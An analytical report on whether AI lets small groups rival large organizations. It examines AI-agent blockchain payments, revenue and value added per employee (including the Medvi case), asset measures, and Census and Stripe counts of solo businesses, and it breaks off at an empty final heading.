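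Agent registration has grown fast. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains by mid-May, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 on 26 blockchains in early August. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since Jin and colleagues counted only about 40,600 agents on Base in August, while Xiong and colleagues had already found 51,000 there in May.

Few of these registrations led to a working service. Xiong and colleagues checked whether each agent had a valid file with at least one live service, and found that 3 percent did on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. More than half of the entries on Ethereum had no link to a file. Owners can also register agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 2.6 percent of the registration transactions created 48 percent of the agents, and the top 1 percent of wallets owned 59 percent of the agents.

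Customer feedback can be unreliable evidence that an agent is active. Jin and colleagues used feedback to measure activity and found that Base had a tenth of the registered agents but 79 percent of the feedback. However, Xiong and colleagues flagged 91 percent of reviewers on Base as Sybils, meaning accounts that one party appears to run in order to pass as many. When they removed those reviews, 87 percent of the rated agents there had none left. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation on Base was about a quarter of a cent.

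Registration is therefore very weak evidence of activity, since people register large numbers of agents whether or not they intend to use them. A working service and a wallet in use are better evidence. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that advertised tools for other software, and 74 percent had sent at least one transaction in seven months. But only about 5 percent of registered agents advertised such tools, and a wallet needed only one transaction in that period to count toward the 74 percent.

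### Measures that cost more to fake

Analysts can keep the speed of blockchain data and make activity harder to fake by counting distinct independent payees. These are sellers who receive money from buyers with no traced link to them. The count should include only sellers above a minimum income, because a single test payment is enough to make a seller look active. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalog listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base, but they used 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 97 had earned at least $100. Two addresses accounted for 77 percent of the listings and had earned about $2,234 in total.

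A signpost could require 1,000 payees that each receive at least $100 in a quarter from ten or more independent buyers. These thresholds are illustrative.

The value that leaves the payer's control is a more direct measure of trade. An operator who faked it by paying strangers would lose the full amount, while sending money in a circle costs almost nothing. The operator could still get the money back through an exchange, where it mixes with other customers' deposits and can't be traced on the blockchain. This takes more work than paying oneself, but exchange fees are low, so the measure will become less reliable if operators start doing it. Proof from outside the blockchain that a seller delivered something, such as a customer's audited records, would help.

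Repeat purchases are a useful signpost only under certain conditions. Among payers active for more than a week, 94 percent of those behind fictitious payments were still active after four weeks, compared with 59 percent of those who paid services in the public catalog. A simple count of repeat customers would therefore favor fictitious payers. A better measure is the number of buyers who keep returning to an independent seller for several months after subsidies end and they have to pay their own fees. Wash traders would then lose money on every payment, while customers who value the service would still have a reason to return.

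All three measures would lag behind a raw count of payments, because repeat purchases have to be tracked for three months and operators may need to be traced before anyone can trust the result. The delay is worth accepting because the raw count rose sixteenfold between October and November 2025 without any sign of broader use.

### What outsiders can't see

Blockchain payments are probably a small part of what agents spend. Visa distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from tiny payments between programs, and existing card networks can easily handle the first kind. Agents placed $20 million in orders through Stripe over four days of holiday shopping in 2026, which is about as much as Ling's upper bound for 280 days on Base.

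Outsiders can see almost none of this card and bank activity. OpenAI and the card networks can recognize a purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, but an agent that signs in with its user's password may look like the user even to the shop. The public record is therefore most complete for the payments that are easiest to fake.

Payments by AI agents could stay low because agents are incapable or because large companies block them. Constantin reported that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets, and that the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them as well. If blocking is the reason payments stay low, that would be evidence that large organizations still hold power over small ones. Agents depend on a few companies even on public blockchains, where one stablecoin, USDC, accounts for 99.6 percent of the value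 TRM counted.

A payment record also doesn't show the size of the group behind it. Ling and colleagues grouped wallets on Base by operator and found that three operators made half of the payments. Without that grouping, the 112 busiest wallets made half, which would suggest a fairly broad set of buyers. An analyst who treated each wallet as a small business would have mistaken the activity of three organizations of unknown size for strong support for the leveling hypothesis. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company with 10,000 employees can pay for all its agents from one wallet.

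Facilitators and wallet companies may know who some of their customers are, but an analyst would still have to find those customers' headcounts, as with other payment data.

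## Revenue and assets per employee

Many companies publish their headcount, which payment records rarely include. Revenue per employee is a year's revenue divided by that headcount. A high ratio may indicate that a small group has the power of a large organization, since a team of five that sells as much as a firm of a thousand has a ratio 200 times as high. The ratio can also be high for other reasons. Founders can raise it without getting more done, and some business models produced very high ratios long before modern AI.

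### How founders can raise the ratio

A founder can make revenue per employee look higher by using the annualized run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a firm sells $1 million a month for eleven months and $3 million during a December promotion, its revenue for the year is $14 million, but its run rate at the end of December is $36 million. Run rates are most misleading for new firms, whose sales can fall as quickly as they rose.

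Pass-through sales also inflate revenue. Suppose a two-person travel agency sells 100,000 flights at $1,000 each and keeps $50 from each sale. Counting the full price gives revenue of $50 million per employee, while counting only the commission gives $2.5 million. US accounting rules let a seller count the full price only if it controls the product before the customer gets it. A private company doesn't have to follow those rules when it gives sales figures to a reporter.

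The headcount is even easier to change. A firm with 40 employees and $8 million in revenue has a ratio of $200,000. If it moves 38 of them to an outside agency, the ratio rises to $4 million, though the same people are doing the same work.

### Value added per person

Value added corrects for pass-through sales because it leaves out everything a firm buys from others. What remains is mostly pay and profit. But dividing value added by the number of the firm's own employees doesn't correct for outsourcing. Suppose the 40-person firm spent $2 million on supplies, so its value added was $6 million, or $150,000 per employee. If the agency charges $3.8 million for the 38 people it takes over, the firm's value added falls to $2.2 million. That is $1.1 million for each of the two remaining employees, more than seven times as much as before.

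The corrected measure counts the outside workers and adds back what the firm pays for their labor:

value added per person = (firm's value added + payments for outsourced labor) ÷ (employees + outsourced workers, in full-time equivalents).

This gives ($2.2 million + $3.8 million) ÷ 40, or $150,000 again. An analyst who counted the outside workers but left out their fees would get only $55,000 and underrate the firm.

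### Medvi's two employees

The best-known example of high revenue per employee is Medvi, the telehealth seller that Altman thought had won him the bet on a one-person billion-dollar company. Matthew Gallagher started it in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and later hired his brother Elliot as the only other employee. Gallagher used AI to write the software, make advertisements and answer customers. The chatbot at first made up drug prices, which Gallagher honored. Medvi had sales of $401 million and 250,000 customers in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, which summarized the *New York Times* profile of April 2026. That is about $200 million per employee. Hims & Hers, a public company in the same business, had revenue of $2.4 billion and 2,442 employees, or about $1 million per employee.

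The $1.8 billion in the headlines was a projection of Medvi's 2026 sales, based on the first months of the year. To reach it, Medvi would have to average $150 million a month in sales, compared with $33 million a month in 2025. Techdirt pointed out that the company had no outside investors and no official valuation.

MEDVi's headcount of two is misleading as well. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, listed contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Because the Gallaghers relied on so many other people, they don't count as a small group.

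The 2025 sales figure is plausible, at $1,604 per customer. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* describes a customer who paid $279.99 for a month's supply of pills through Medvi. At that price, the average customer bought a little under six months' worth. But those payments had to cover the drugs, doctors and shipping, so much of the revenue probably went to other companies.

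Profit leaves out such payments. Medvi's reported net margin was 16.2 percent, or about $65 million, as Cusano (2026) calculated in *TTA's Spring Bigness*. How impressive that is depends on how many people did the work. If each customer needed 15 minutes of a clinician's time and six parcels that took five minutes each to prepare, serving 250,000 customers took 187,500 hours, or about a year's work for 100 full-time people. These times are guesses, and the estimate leaves out customer support, engineers and advertising agencies, so the true number of workers could be several hundred.

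The table below assumes that everyone, inside or outside the company, earns $100,000 a year. It ignores interest, taxes, depreciation and the suppliers' own profits.

| Who is counted | Profit per person | Value added per person |
|---|---|---|
| Medvi, the two employees | $32.5 million | $32.6 million |
| Medvi, 100 people | $650,000 | $750,000 |
| Medvi, 500 people | $130,000 | $230,000 |
| Medvi, 1,200 people | $54,000 | $154,000 |
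| Hims & Hers, 2,442 employees | $54,000 | $154,000 |

Medvi's revenue per employee was about 200 times that of Hims & Hers. Its value added per person was about five times as high if 100 people did Medvi's work, and one and a half times as high if 500 did. The true lead may be larger, because the table leaves out any outside labor that Hims & Hers uses. So AI may well have made Medvi more productive than its rival. But *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) reports that Medvi was one of at least a dozen similar storefronts that relied on OpenLoop. Medvi appears to be the largest of them, so part of its lead may be luck.

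The court filings that Keeler examined also show how little of the business Medvi controlled. Medvi paid a contractor called The Offer for each customer it brought in, and The Offer claimed to have generated tens of millions of dollars in sales a month. In August 2025 a direct competitor bought The Offer's business, including almost a year of data on Medvi's traffic and customer acquisition costs. A company that did its own marketing would have been much less exposed.

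### Medvi's legal trouble and the editor's note

Some of Medvi's profit may also have come from marketing that a firm with a legal department would have avoided. On February 20, 2026, six weeks before the profile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter about its compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix and the agency doesn't approve. The FDA objected to statements that falsely suggested Medvi had made the drugs or that the agency had evaluated them. It warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction.

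The letter was one of 30 that the FDA announced it had sent to telehealth companies, and Moon, Alkire and Close listed Medvi among the recipients. Medvi said in April that the website belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer that earns a commission, and that Medvi had never received a letter. But Buntz found that the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi's legal name. Companies have 15 working days to reply, and Cusano found no reply on the FDA's website in April. In June the agency sent letters to 25 more telehealth sellers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

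In early April, Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi ads in Meta's public ad library, many from doctors who apparently didn't exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates ran perhaps 30 percent of the advertising and that Medvi tried to remove ads that broke its rules on AI-generated doctors. Moneywise reported that consumer groups had already asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in September 2025 to investigate Medvi and five other companies.

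By April 2026, Keeler had counted four federal lawsuits and one state case involving Medvi. Two were about unwanted text messages, and the plaintiff had dropped one of them. In a third, a customer sued OpenLoop and a pharmacy, but not Medvi, over weight-loss pills that allegedly couldn't work. The fourth, a class action filed in March, accuses Medvi of profiting from affiliates' spam email. It seeks $1,000 per email for a class of at least 100,000 people. If each person received one email, the total would be at least $100 million, more than Medvi's reported profit for 2025.

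The state case produced the most reliable evidence about Medvi's finances. The Offer sued over two unpaid invoices totaling about $1.06 million. Gallagher said in a sworn declaration that Medvi "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to". In March a judge allowed The Offer to attach assets of the company and of Gallagher personally, which secures them in case it wins. Lying under oath can lead to prosecution, so the declaration is better evidence that Medvi had money than an interview would be, but it doesn't confirm the $401 million.

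The *New York Times* saw Medvi's financial records and said it had used them to verify revenue and profit. This is stronger evidence than a founder's word but weaker than an audit, in which accountants test a sample of transactions and usually check balances with the bank. On April 10 the newspaper added the FDA letter and the spam lawsuit to its article. In an editor's note that left the sales figures unchanged, it wrote, "Our piece should have included that information", as Dupré reported in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*.

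Larger firms in this business face legal trouble too. In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, alleging that it had shared patients' health data with advertisers and misled customers (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). The company called the claims "baseless". Compliance staff therefore don't guarantee good behavior, and both companies' profits may shrink once courts and regulators have resolved their cases.

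### AI companies and other large firms

Epoch AI describes revenue per employee at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic as remarkably high and compares it with that of large public technology companies. One of these companies is the chipmaker Nvidia, whose annual report implies $5.1 million per employee. The business magazine Forbes reports $4.4 million, so even for a public company the ratio depends on the source.

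The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain, because news of their staff numbers comes out less often than news of their revenue. Epoch AI fills the gap by assuming that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. For example, an AI company with annual revenue of $40 billion that had 4,000 employees six months ago would now have about 5,360 employees, and revenue of $7.5 million per employee, if its staff had kept growing by 5 percent a month. If growth had sped up to 10 percent a month, it would have about 7,090 employees and revenue of $5.6 million per employee.

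OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, so neither is a small group. They also spend heavily on computing power from other companies, so their value added per employee is much lower than their revenue per employee. If the imaginary company spent $30 billion of its $40 billion in revenue on computing power from other companies, its revenue of $7.5 million per employee would correspond to value added of less than $1.9 million per employee.

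Small AI firms also report high ratios, but usually based on run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year. Auditors don't check run rates, and customers who pay monthly can leave before the year is over. In 2025 the Swedish company Lovable, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, announced a run rate of $100 million with 45 employees. The presentation-software company Gamma announced the same figure with about 50. Both had roughly $2 million per employee, less than half of Nvidia's ratio. Both also build on AI models from other developers. If they paid those developers half of their revenue, their value added would be at most about $1 million per person, which would still be impressive.

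Large firms' ratios have also risen. Nvidia had about 26,000 employees and $27 billion in revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, or about $1 million per employee. Its ratio has since grown fivefold. Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips and doesn't count their workers, but its value added is still high because it keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. Meta's ratio rose from about $1.3 million in 2022 to $2.2 million in 2024, while it cut its staff from about 86,000 to 74,000.

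These increases don't show that AI made employees more productive, because Nvidia profited from demand for AI chips and Meta had hired heavily during the pandemic. But a startup whose revenue per employee doubled while Nvidia's grew fivefold still fell further behind it on this measure. Comparisons also have to stay within one industry. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees and revenue of roughly $320,000 per employee, which reflects the labor that shops need more than any failure to use AI.

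### Small, valuable teams before modern AI

Facebook paid $77 million per employee for Instagram in 2012, although Instagram had no revenue. Two years later, it agreed to pay about $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp, which had 55 employees. That was an extraordinary $345 million per employee, while WhatsApp's revenue in 2013 was only about $10 million, or less than $190,000 per employee, which is ordinary for a company.

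Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, also had high revenue per employee. Industry analysts estimated that it took in about $1 billion in 2018 with around 50 employees, or $20 million each. The company is private, so this figure is uncertain, but even half of it would be $10 million per employee, about twice Nvidia's $5.1 million.

All three companies ran software that users filled with their own photographs, messages or advertisements. Serving one more user cost almost nothing, and each new user made the service more attractive to others. A high price or ratio would therefore be stronger evidence of AI's effect in a business that has always needed many workers, such as accounting, insurance claims or building design. For example, there is no obvious precedent for a ten-person accounting firm that, without contractors, serves as many clients as a 500-person firm.

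### Assets owned, managed and valued

Assets per employee measures how much a group can own relative to its size, not how much it can produce. People use "assets" to mean three different things, and adding them together would be a mistake.

| Kind | What it lets the group do | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Assets owned, minus debts | Spend, lend or pledge them, or buy other companies | Mostly courts and tax authorities |
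| Assets managed for clients | Choose investments, often vote the shares, and earn a fee | The clients, by withdrawing their money |
| Valuation | Sell shares at that price, if buyers can be found | Anyone who decides not to buy |

Valuation is the weakest evidence that a small group has gained the power of a large organization. If an investor pays $20 million for 2 percent of a five-person startup, the company is worth $1 billion on paper, or $200 million per employee, but it has only received $20 million. The founders can't spend the other $980 million on staff, and most of it could disappear if an investor in the next round offers a much lower price.

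Owned assets bring more power, but assets per employee again depend on whom an analyst counts. At the end of 2024, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway had assets of about $1.15 trillion and 27 people at its headquarters, or about $43 billion per person. Its subsidiaries, which include a railroad and several insurers, employed most of its roughly 390,000 workers. Counting everyone lowers the figure to about $3 million. The people at headquarters have enormous power through one of the largest organizations in the United States.

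Even a correct figure for assets per employee may have nothing to do with AI. An heir with $5 billion and a staff of ten has $500 million per employee, which was also possible a century ago. To detect a new kind of power, an analyst would have to look for groups that started with little and quickly gained large assets without hiring.

### Form ADV

Managed assets are the easiest of the three kinds to study in the United States, because most large investment advisers must file Form ADV, which anyone can look up on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Item 5, the adviser states roughly how many employees it has, how many of them advise on investments, and its regulatory assets under management, a standardized total. An adviser must update the form within 90 days of the end of its fiscal year. Deliberately making a false statement on the form is a federal crime, and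 the SEC can also fine the adviser or bar it from the industry. Lying on the form is therefore much riskier than lying in an interview, though the SEC examines only a minority of advisers each year.

Dividing assets by employees can still overstate how much client money each worker manages. The employee count leaves out clerical workers and any outside firms that handle trading or accounting. The asset total includes borrowed money and sums that clients have promised to a fund but not yet paid in. Suppose an adviser with ten employees manages $1 billion of clients' money, borrows another $1 billion to invest, and has been promised $500 million more. Its form would show $2.5 billion, or $250 million per employee, but the clients' own money is only $100 million per employee. At a fee of 1 percent of that money, the firm's revenue is $1 million per employee.

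The hedge fund firm Situational Awareness is a natural test case. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded it in 2024 to invest in companies that benefit from AI, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had $11.6 trillion under management and about 21,000 employees at the end of 2024, or about $550 million per employee. To match that ratio, Situational Awareness could have employed only about three people. BlackRock was ahead of almost any small fund by this measure because managing an index fund takes about the same work whether it holds $1 billion or $100 billion.

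Managed assets per employee were also high before modern AI. In 2016 Steve Edmundson ran the investments of Nevada's $35 billion public pension fund with no investment staff, mainly by putting the money into index funds. He couldn't spend the money or use it for political ends, and the fund's board could have dismissed him. The rise of a few small AI-focused funds is therefore weak evidence for leveling, even when the figures are accurate.

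Smaller advisers to private funds can file a shorter version of Form ADV that omits the questions about staff and total assets, and family offices, which invest one family's wealth, usually don't have to file at all. A small group investing its own fortune would therefore be missing from the data, even though it could use its money more freely than an adviser could use clients' money.

### When the business model explains the ratio

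Tether, the largest issuer of stablecoins, reported a profit of more than $13 billion for 2024. It had between 100 and 200 employees, according to press accounts, so it earned $65 million to $130 million per employee, more than almost any other company in history. This high figure is not mainly the result of automation.

Customers give Tether dollars and receive tokens that pay no interest. Tether invests most of the dollars in US government debt and keeps the interest. An issuer with 100 employees that holds $100 billion at 4 percent earns $4 billion a year, or $40 million per employee. If interest rates fell to 0.1 percent, close to where they were in 2021, revenue per employee would fall to $1 million, even with the same staff, work and technology. Part of Tether's profit in 2024 also came from increases in the price of its gold and bitcoin.

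A simple check is whether the ratio would stay high without the firm's AI tools. Tether would still collect interest. Medvi would have to hire writers, programmers and customer-service staff, but would still have its doctors and pharmacies through OpenLoop. An accounting firm whose AI agents prepared thousands of tax returns would lose its high ratio.

Tether has power because it decides where to invest well over $100 billion and can freeze its tokens. But its reserves mostly back what it owes to customers, who can ask for their dollars back, so only what remains after those debts should count as Tether's own wealth.

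### What audits and filings add

Better checks make both ratios more reliable, but they take time.

| Source | What it provides | Who checks it | Delay after year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's announcement | Run rate, employees | Usually nobody | A few days |
| US public company's annual report | Revenue, assets, employees | An auditor, for the accounts | 60 to 90 days |
| Form ADV | Managed assets, employees | SEC staff, for some advisers | Up to 90 days |
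| British private company's accounts | Assets, average employees, often revenue | An auditor, above certain sizes | Up to 9 months |
| US business tax return | Income and expenses | The tax office, for some returns | 2 to 10 months, but confidential |

Auditors check revenue and assets, the top half of the ratio, but the number of employees usually appears in a part of the annual report that they don't audit. The company is liable for a false employee count, but it can give a true one that leaves out contractors. US tax records help a little, because businesses must report many payments to individual contractors. They don't have to report most payments to corporations, so tax officials would learn about a freelance engineer but not about OpenLoop's staff.

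British records come closest to what an analyst needs, because most private companies there have to file accounts that give their average number of employees. A company can generally skip the audit only if it meets at least two of three conditions: revenue of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. A five-person firm with revenue of £100 million and assets of £20 million would meet only one, so it would need an audit. The small firms of most interest would therefore have audited accounts, although the accounts covering January's sales might not appear until 21 months later.

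Waiting for audited figures is worthwhile when an analyst wants to know whether power has shifted, but it gives up much of the early warning. As a compromise, an analyst can start watching a firm when it announces a run rate and count it only once audited figures appear.

The signpost also needs a minimum total, because a consultant who earns $5 million alone has a very high ratio but little power. A thousand people would produce about $150 million in value added a year at the $154,000 per person estimated for Hims & Hers. An analyst could therefore count firms in which no more than 50 people, including outsourced workers, produce at least $150 million in value added a year, which is at least $3 million per person. This would exclude Medvi because of its outsourced workers and Tether because it has too many employees.

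Craigslist would probably have met this threshold in 2018, so a single firm above it is weak evidence. A steady rise in the number of such firms would be much stronger evidence, especially in industries that used to need large staffs. To show a relative gain, their combined value added would also have to grow faster than that of firms with more than a thousand people.

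## Counts of one-person businesses and what they earn

Counts of all high-earning small firms are needed to tell whether such firms are becoming more common, and the totals depend on who is counting and what they count.

### Who counts small firms, and how quickly

Nonemployer businesses have receipts but no paid employees. The Census Bureau identifies them from tax returns and generally leaves out any with receipts below $1,000 a year. It counted 30.4 million of them in 2023, with total receipts of nearly $1.8 trillion (Census Bureau, 2026).

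The bureau also counts new business applications, which are mainly requests for an employer identification number (EIN), a tax number that a business can get before it has any employees or customers. Private companies such as Stripe and Carta publish figures on their own customers. Stripe, a payment company, sets up companies online through its Atlas service and also has records of its customers' sales. Carta makes software that records who owns a startup's shares.

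| Source | What it counts | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nonemployer Statistics | Businesses that filed tax returns and had no payroll | 16 to 32 months after the end of the year |
| New business applications | Requests for a tax number | One to two weeks |
| Stripe Atlas | Companies it sets up | Almost none for early 2026 figures, but Stripe chooses when to publish |
| Carta | Startups that use its software | About five months for the first half of 2025 |
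| Stripe payments | Sales through Stripe | About six months for 2025 |

Nonemployer Statistics are the slowest to appear because owners have to file their tax returns first. The Census Bureau released the 2022 figures on December 12, 2024 (Census Bureau, 2024) and the 2023 figures on May 15, 2025 (Census Bureau, 2025). The pandemic delayed the 2020 figures until August 2023. Even if the 2026 figures come out as quickly as the 2023 figures did, they will not appear until about May 2028.

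Data on business applications come out quickly but are weak evidence of power. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) describes a home health aide who files for a tax number so that she can see private clients on weekends. She counts as a new business, though she keeps her job and doesn't plan to hire anyone. Wink reported that solo filings had more than doubled since 2019, while filings by people who planned to pay wages were below their 2019 level. Full-time business owners stayed at about 6.1 percent of working Americans. If most of the additional filers had gone on to live off their businesses, that share should have risen.

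### A trend older than AI agents

The number of one-person businesses was growing long before AI could help run them. The Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) traces this growth back to 1997. The number of nonemployers grew by 4.9 percent in 2021 and 4.7 percent in 2022, then by only 2.1 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

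Much of the growth came from driving and delivery. *Nonemployer Statistics (NES)*, a guide to the data for researchers of gig work, reports that nonemployers rose from 24 million in 2015 to 30 million in 2023. Those in transportation and warehousing rose from 1.5 million to 4 million, accounting for about two-fifths of the increase. A driver who finds passengers through an app has no employees but depends on a large company.

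Startups with employees have also been getting smaller. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) cites a business professor who said that companies less than a year old averaged seven to nine workers 15 or 20 years ago, and three or four by the early 2020s.

The recent acceleration is more plausibly an effect of AI. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that Nasdaq's research institute linked the rise in one-person businesses to generative AI and coding agents. The pattern across industries gives the link some support, although the two could be rising together without being connected. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story, cites a Bank of America economist's analysis of the Census data. Applications in the information industry had risen by nearly 45 percent in a year, the most of any industry,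 and the share of applicants planning to hire had also fallen the most there. That is what one would expect if coding agents were replacing first employees.

### How a new cutoff created high earners

The official count of high-earning solo businesses jumped in 2022 because the Census Bureau changed its rules. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) explains that the bureau had assumed any business with receipts above a certain cutoff must have employees, and reclassified it as an employer even if it reported none. By the early 2020s the bureau had noticed solo businesses with high receipts that didn't seem to be hiring, so it raised the cutoffs.

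Suppose 400 solo consultants each have receipts of $2 million in both 2021 and 2022. If the official count leaves out businesses with receipts above $1 million in 2021 and above $5 million in 2022, the number of solo consultants it shows above $1 million rises from zero to 400, even though their receipts did not change. The Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* advises against treating several years of the data as a time series.

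The bureau's new cutoffs still vary by industry and allow higher receipts in fields such as investment and entertainment. This probably affects which solo businesses appear among those with the highest receipts. In 2022, according to the Census Bureau (2025), 542 nonemployers in finance and insurance had receipts above $5 million, as did 322 in arts, entertainment and recreation. Professional, scientific and technical services, which include programming for clients, had five. Software publishers belong to the information sector, which had none. A one-person software company with receipts of $10 million might have existed that year, but the bureau could have counted it as an employer.

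Other errors come from using payroll to decide who works alone. A company that leases all its staff from another firm has no payroll of its own, so the bureau sometimes counts it as a nonemployer. Contractors don't appear on a payroll either, and *Not So Solo* (Bowen 2026) found that many solo owners rely on networks of them. But an owner who works alone and draws a salary from the company is a paid employee, so the company counts as an employer. Successful founders often pay themselves this way, so the nonemployer count can miss businesses that would be evidence for leveling.

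### Pandemic loans and empty filings

In 2020 the federal government created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses and often forgave the debt. Tedeschi and colleagues noted that applicants needed little more than an employer identification number (EIN). An EIN is free, and a person with no employees could borrow up to $20,833, so getting an EIN for a business that didn't exist could be very profitable. Economists found that EIN applications that year shifted toward businesses unlikely to hire. The surge in applications from such businesses partly reversed as the program wound down.

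The current rise began in late 2024, more than three years after the program stopped taking applications. Tedeschi and colleagues argued that fraud isn't driving it, partly because no comparable subsidy now rewards people for filing. The lack of a subsidy makes a repeat of 2020 unlikely, but people could still file dishonestly for other reasons, such as to open seller accounts under many names. AI has also made the paperwork easier for both honest and dishonest filers.

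They also found that new businesses on Stripe were reaching high sales sooner. The share that reached $1 million in total revenue within a year of going live was about 30 percent higher among businesses that joined in 2025 than among those that joined in 2023, and about three times as high as among those from 2019. If empty companies made up a growing part of Stripe's new customers, this share should have fallen. A company that faked its sales would also have to pay card fees on them.

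But an empty company that never opens a Stripe account can't affect the result. Suppose 1,000 people file applications, 400 of them start selling through Stripe, and 4 of those 400, or 1 percent, reach $1 million. If another 1,000 people file and never sell anything, the share is still 1 percent. The evidence therefore shows that Stripe's new customers are real businesses, but not how many of the extra applications became real businesses.

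The same figures make it harder to credit AI agents with the growth. If the share tripled from 2019 to 2025 and rose by 30 percent from 2023 to 2025, it must have grown about 2.3-fold from 2019 to 2023, or roughly 23 percent a year, compared with 14 percent a year afterward. The pandemic's boost to online shopping probably explains part of the earlier growth. Inflation also contributed, because prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025 while the threshold stayed at $1 million.

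Tedeschi and colleagues also noted that business registrations have risen since 2017 by about 40 percent in Australia, 70 percent in Finland and 80 percent in France. An American loan program or fraud scheme can't explain those increases. However, Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026) attributes much of the French rise to micro-entrepreneurs, who may be doing the same kind of part-time work as Wink's health aide.

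Fraud is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. But an honest filing can still lead to almost no business, so the number of applications remains a poor measure of power.

### Solo businesses above $1 million

Stripe's income figures are closer to what an analyst needs. The Peak's *solopreneur businesses are on the rise* reported that the number of solo businesses earning more than $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that the numbers earning more than $5 million and $10 million nearly tripled. The *Wall Street Journal* story put the number earning more than $1 million in the thousands.

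These counts rely on a proxy because Stripe can't directly observe how many people work at a business. Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledged that Stripe can't tell solo businesses from employers when they sign up. A business that looks solo in payment data could have contractors or a team on another company's payroll, as Medvi did.

Stripe's own growth could also explain much of the increase. Businesses on Stripe took in $1.4 trillion in 2024, up 38 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Stripe’s Annual Letter* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives $1.9 trillion for 2025, up 34 percent. Total volume rose to about 1.85 times its 2023 level by 2025 (1.38 × 1.34), partly because businesses moved to Stripe from other payment companies. A solo business that switched would have been added to Stripe's count even if its revenue had not grown.

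Growth of existing customers has a similar effect. In many economies, about half as many firms have sales above $2 million as above $1 million, and the pattern repeats at higher levels. If firms on Stripe followed this pattern and each grew by 85 percent, the number above any threshold would grow to about 1.85 times its original size. That is close to the doubling at $1 million but well short of the near-tripling at $10 million. The rise at $10 million is therefore more interesting, but an analyst would still need the same count for large firms on Stripe to know whether solo businesses gained on them.

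Revenue is also a poor measure of how much a founder keeps. The *Wall Street Journal* described Ben Broca, who has 10,000 paying customers, expected revenue of $10 million in 2026 and no employees. He lost money on many customers because of what he paid Anthropic to use Claude, and later switched to free Chinese models. Nolan reported that AI bills at some lean startups run to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Even if Broca had no such costs, his $10 million would be only a fifteenth of the $150 million in value added that a thousand people might produce.

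### Why 63 percent and 36.3 percent can both be right

Reports on solo founders often cite two very different figures. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that solo founders started 63 percent of the C corporations formed through Stripe Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. (A C corporation is the legal form that venture investors usually prefer.) *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025) reports that 36.3 percent of new startups on Carta had solo founders in the first half of 2025, up from 23.7 percent in 2019.

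Stripe's figure is more recent, but that explains only a little of the gap. Carta's share had been rising by about two percentage points a year. Even at triple that pace, it would have reached only about 42 percent by the date of Stripe's figure.

The more likely explanation is that the two companies have different customers. Carta's figure covers US startups that use its software, and a founder who owns all the shares has less need of software to track them. Atlas lets anyone set up a company and a bank account within two business days, which suits a person trying out an idea alone. It also serves founders around the world, and Stripe reported that 24 percent of Atlas teams with more than one founder were spread over several countries. Solo Founders (2026), which invests in people who start companies alone, fairly described the two figures as pointing in the same direction, but neither is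 an estimate for American businesses as a whole.

A solo founder may also have employees. Walker and Shad found that startups with one founder made their first hire after a median of 399 days, compared with 480 days for startups with several founders. Someone without a cofounder may need help sooner. The share of solo founders therefore measures how many people own a company at the start, and a company with one founder can have 500 employees a few years later.

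Solo founders also attract less money. They led 30 percent of the startups founded in 2024 but received 14.7 percent of the cash that startups raised that year by selling shares at a set price. Taken at face value, these figures mean the average solo-led startup raised about 40 percent as much as the average startup with a team. The true gap is probably smaller, because much of the cash went to older companies, which were less likely to have solo founders. If solo founders led 25 percent of all the companies seeking money, their companies raised about half as much on average as those with teams.

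Solo founders may raise less because they need less, since agents cost less than engineers, or because investors doubt that one person can build a large company. Walker and Shad noted that solo founders' share of venture money was growing, which fits leveling slightly better than concentration.

### General gains or a few winners

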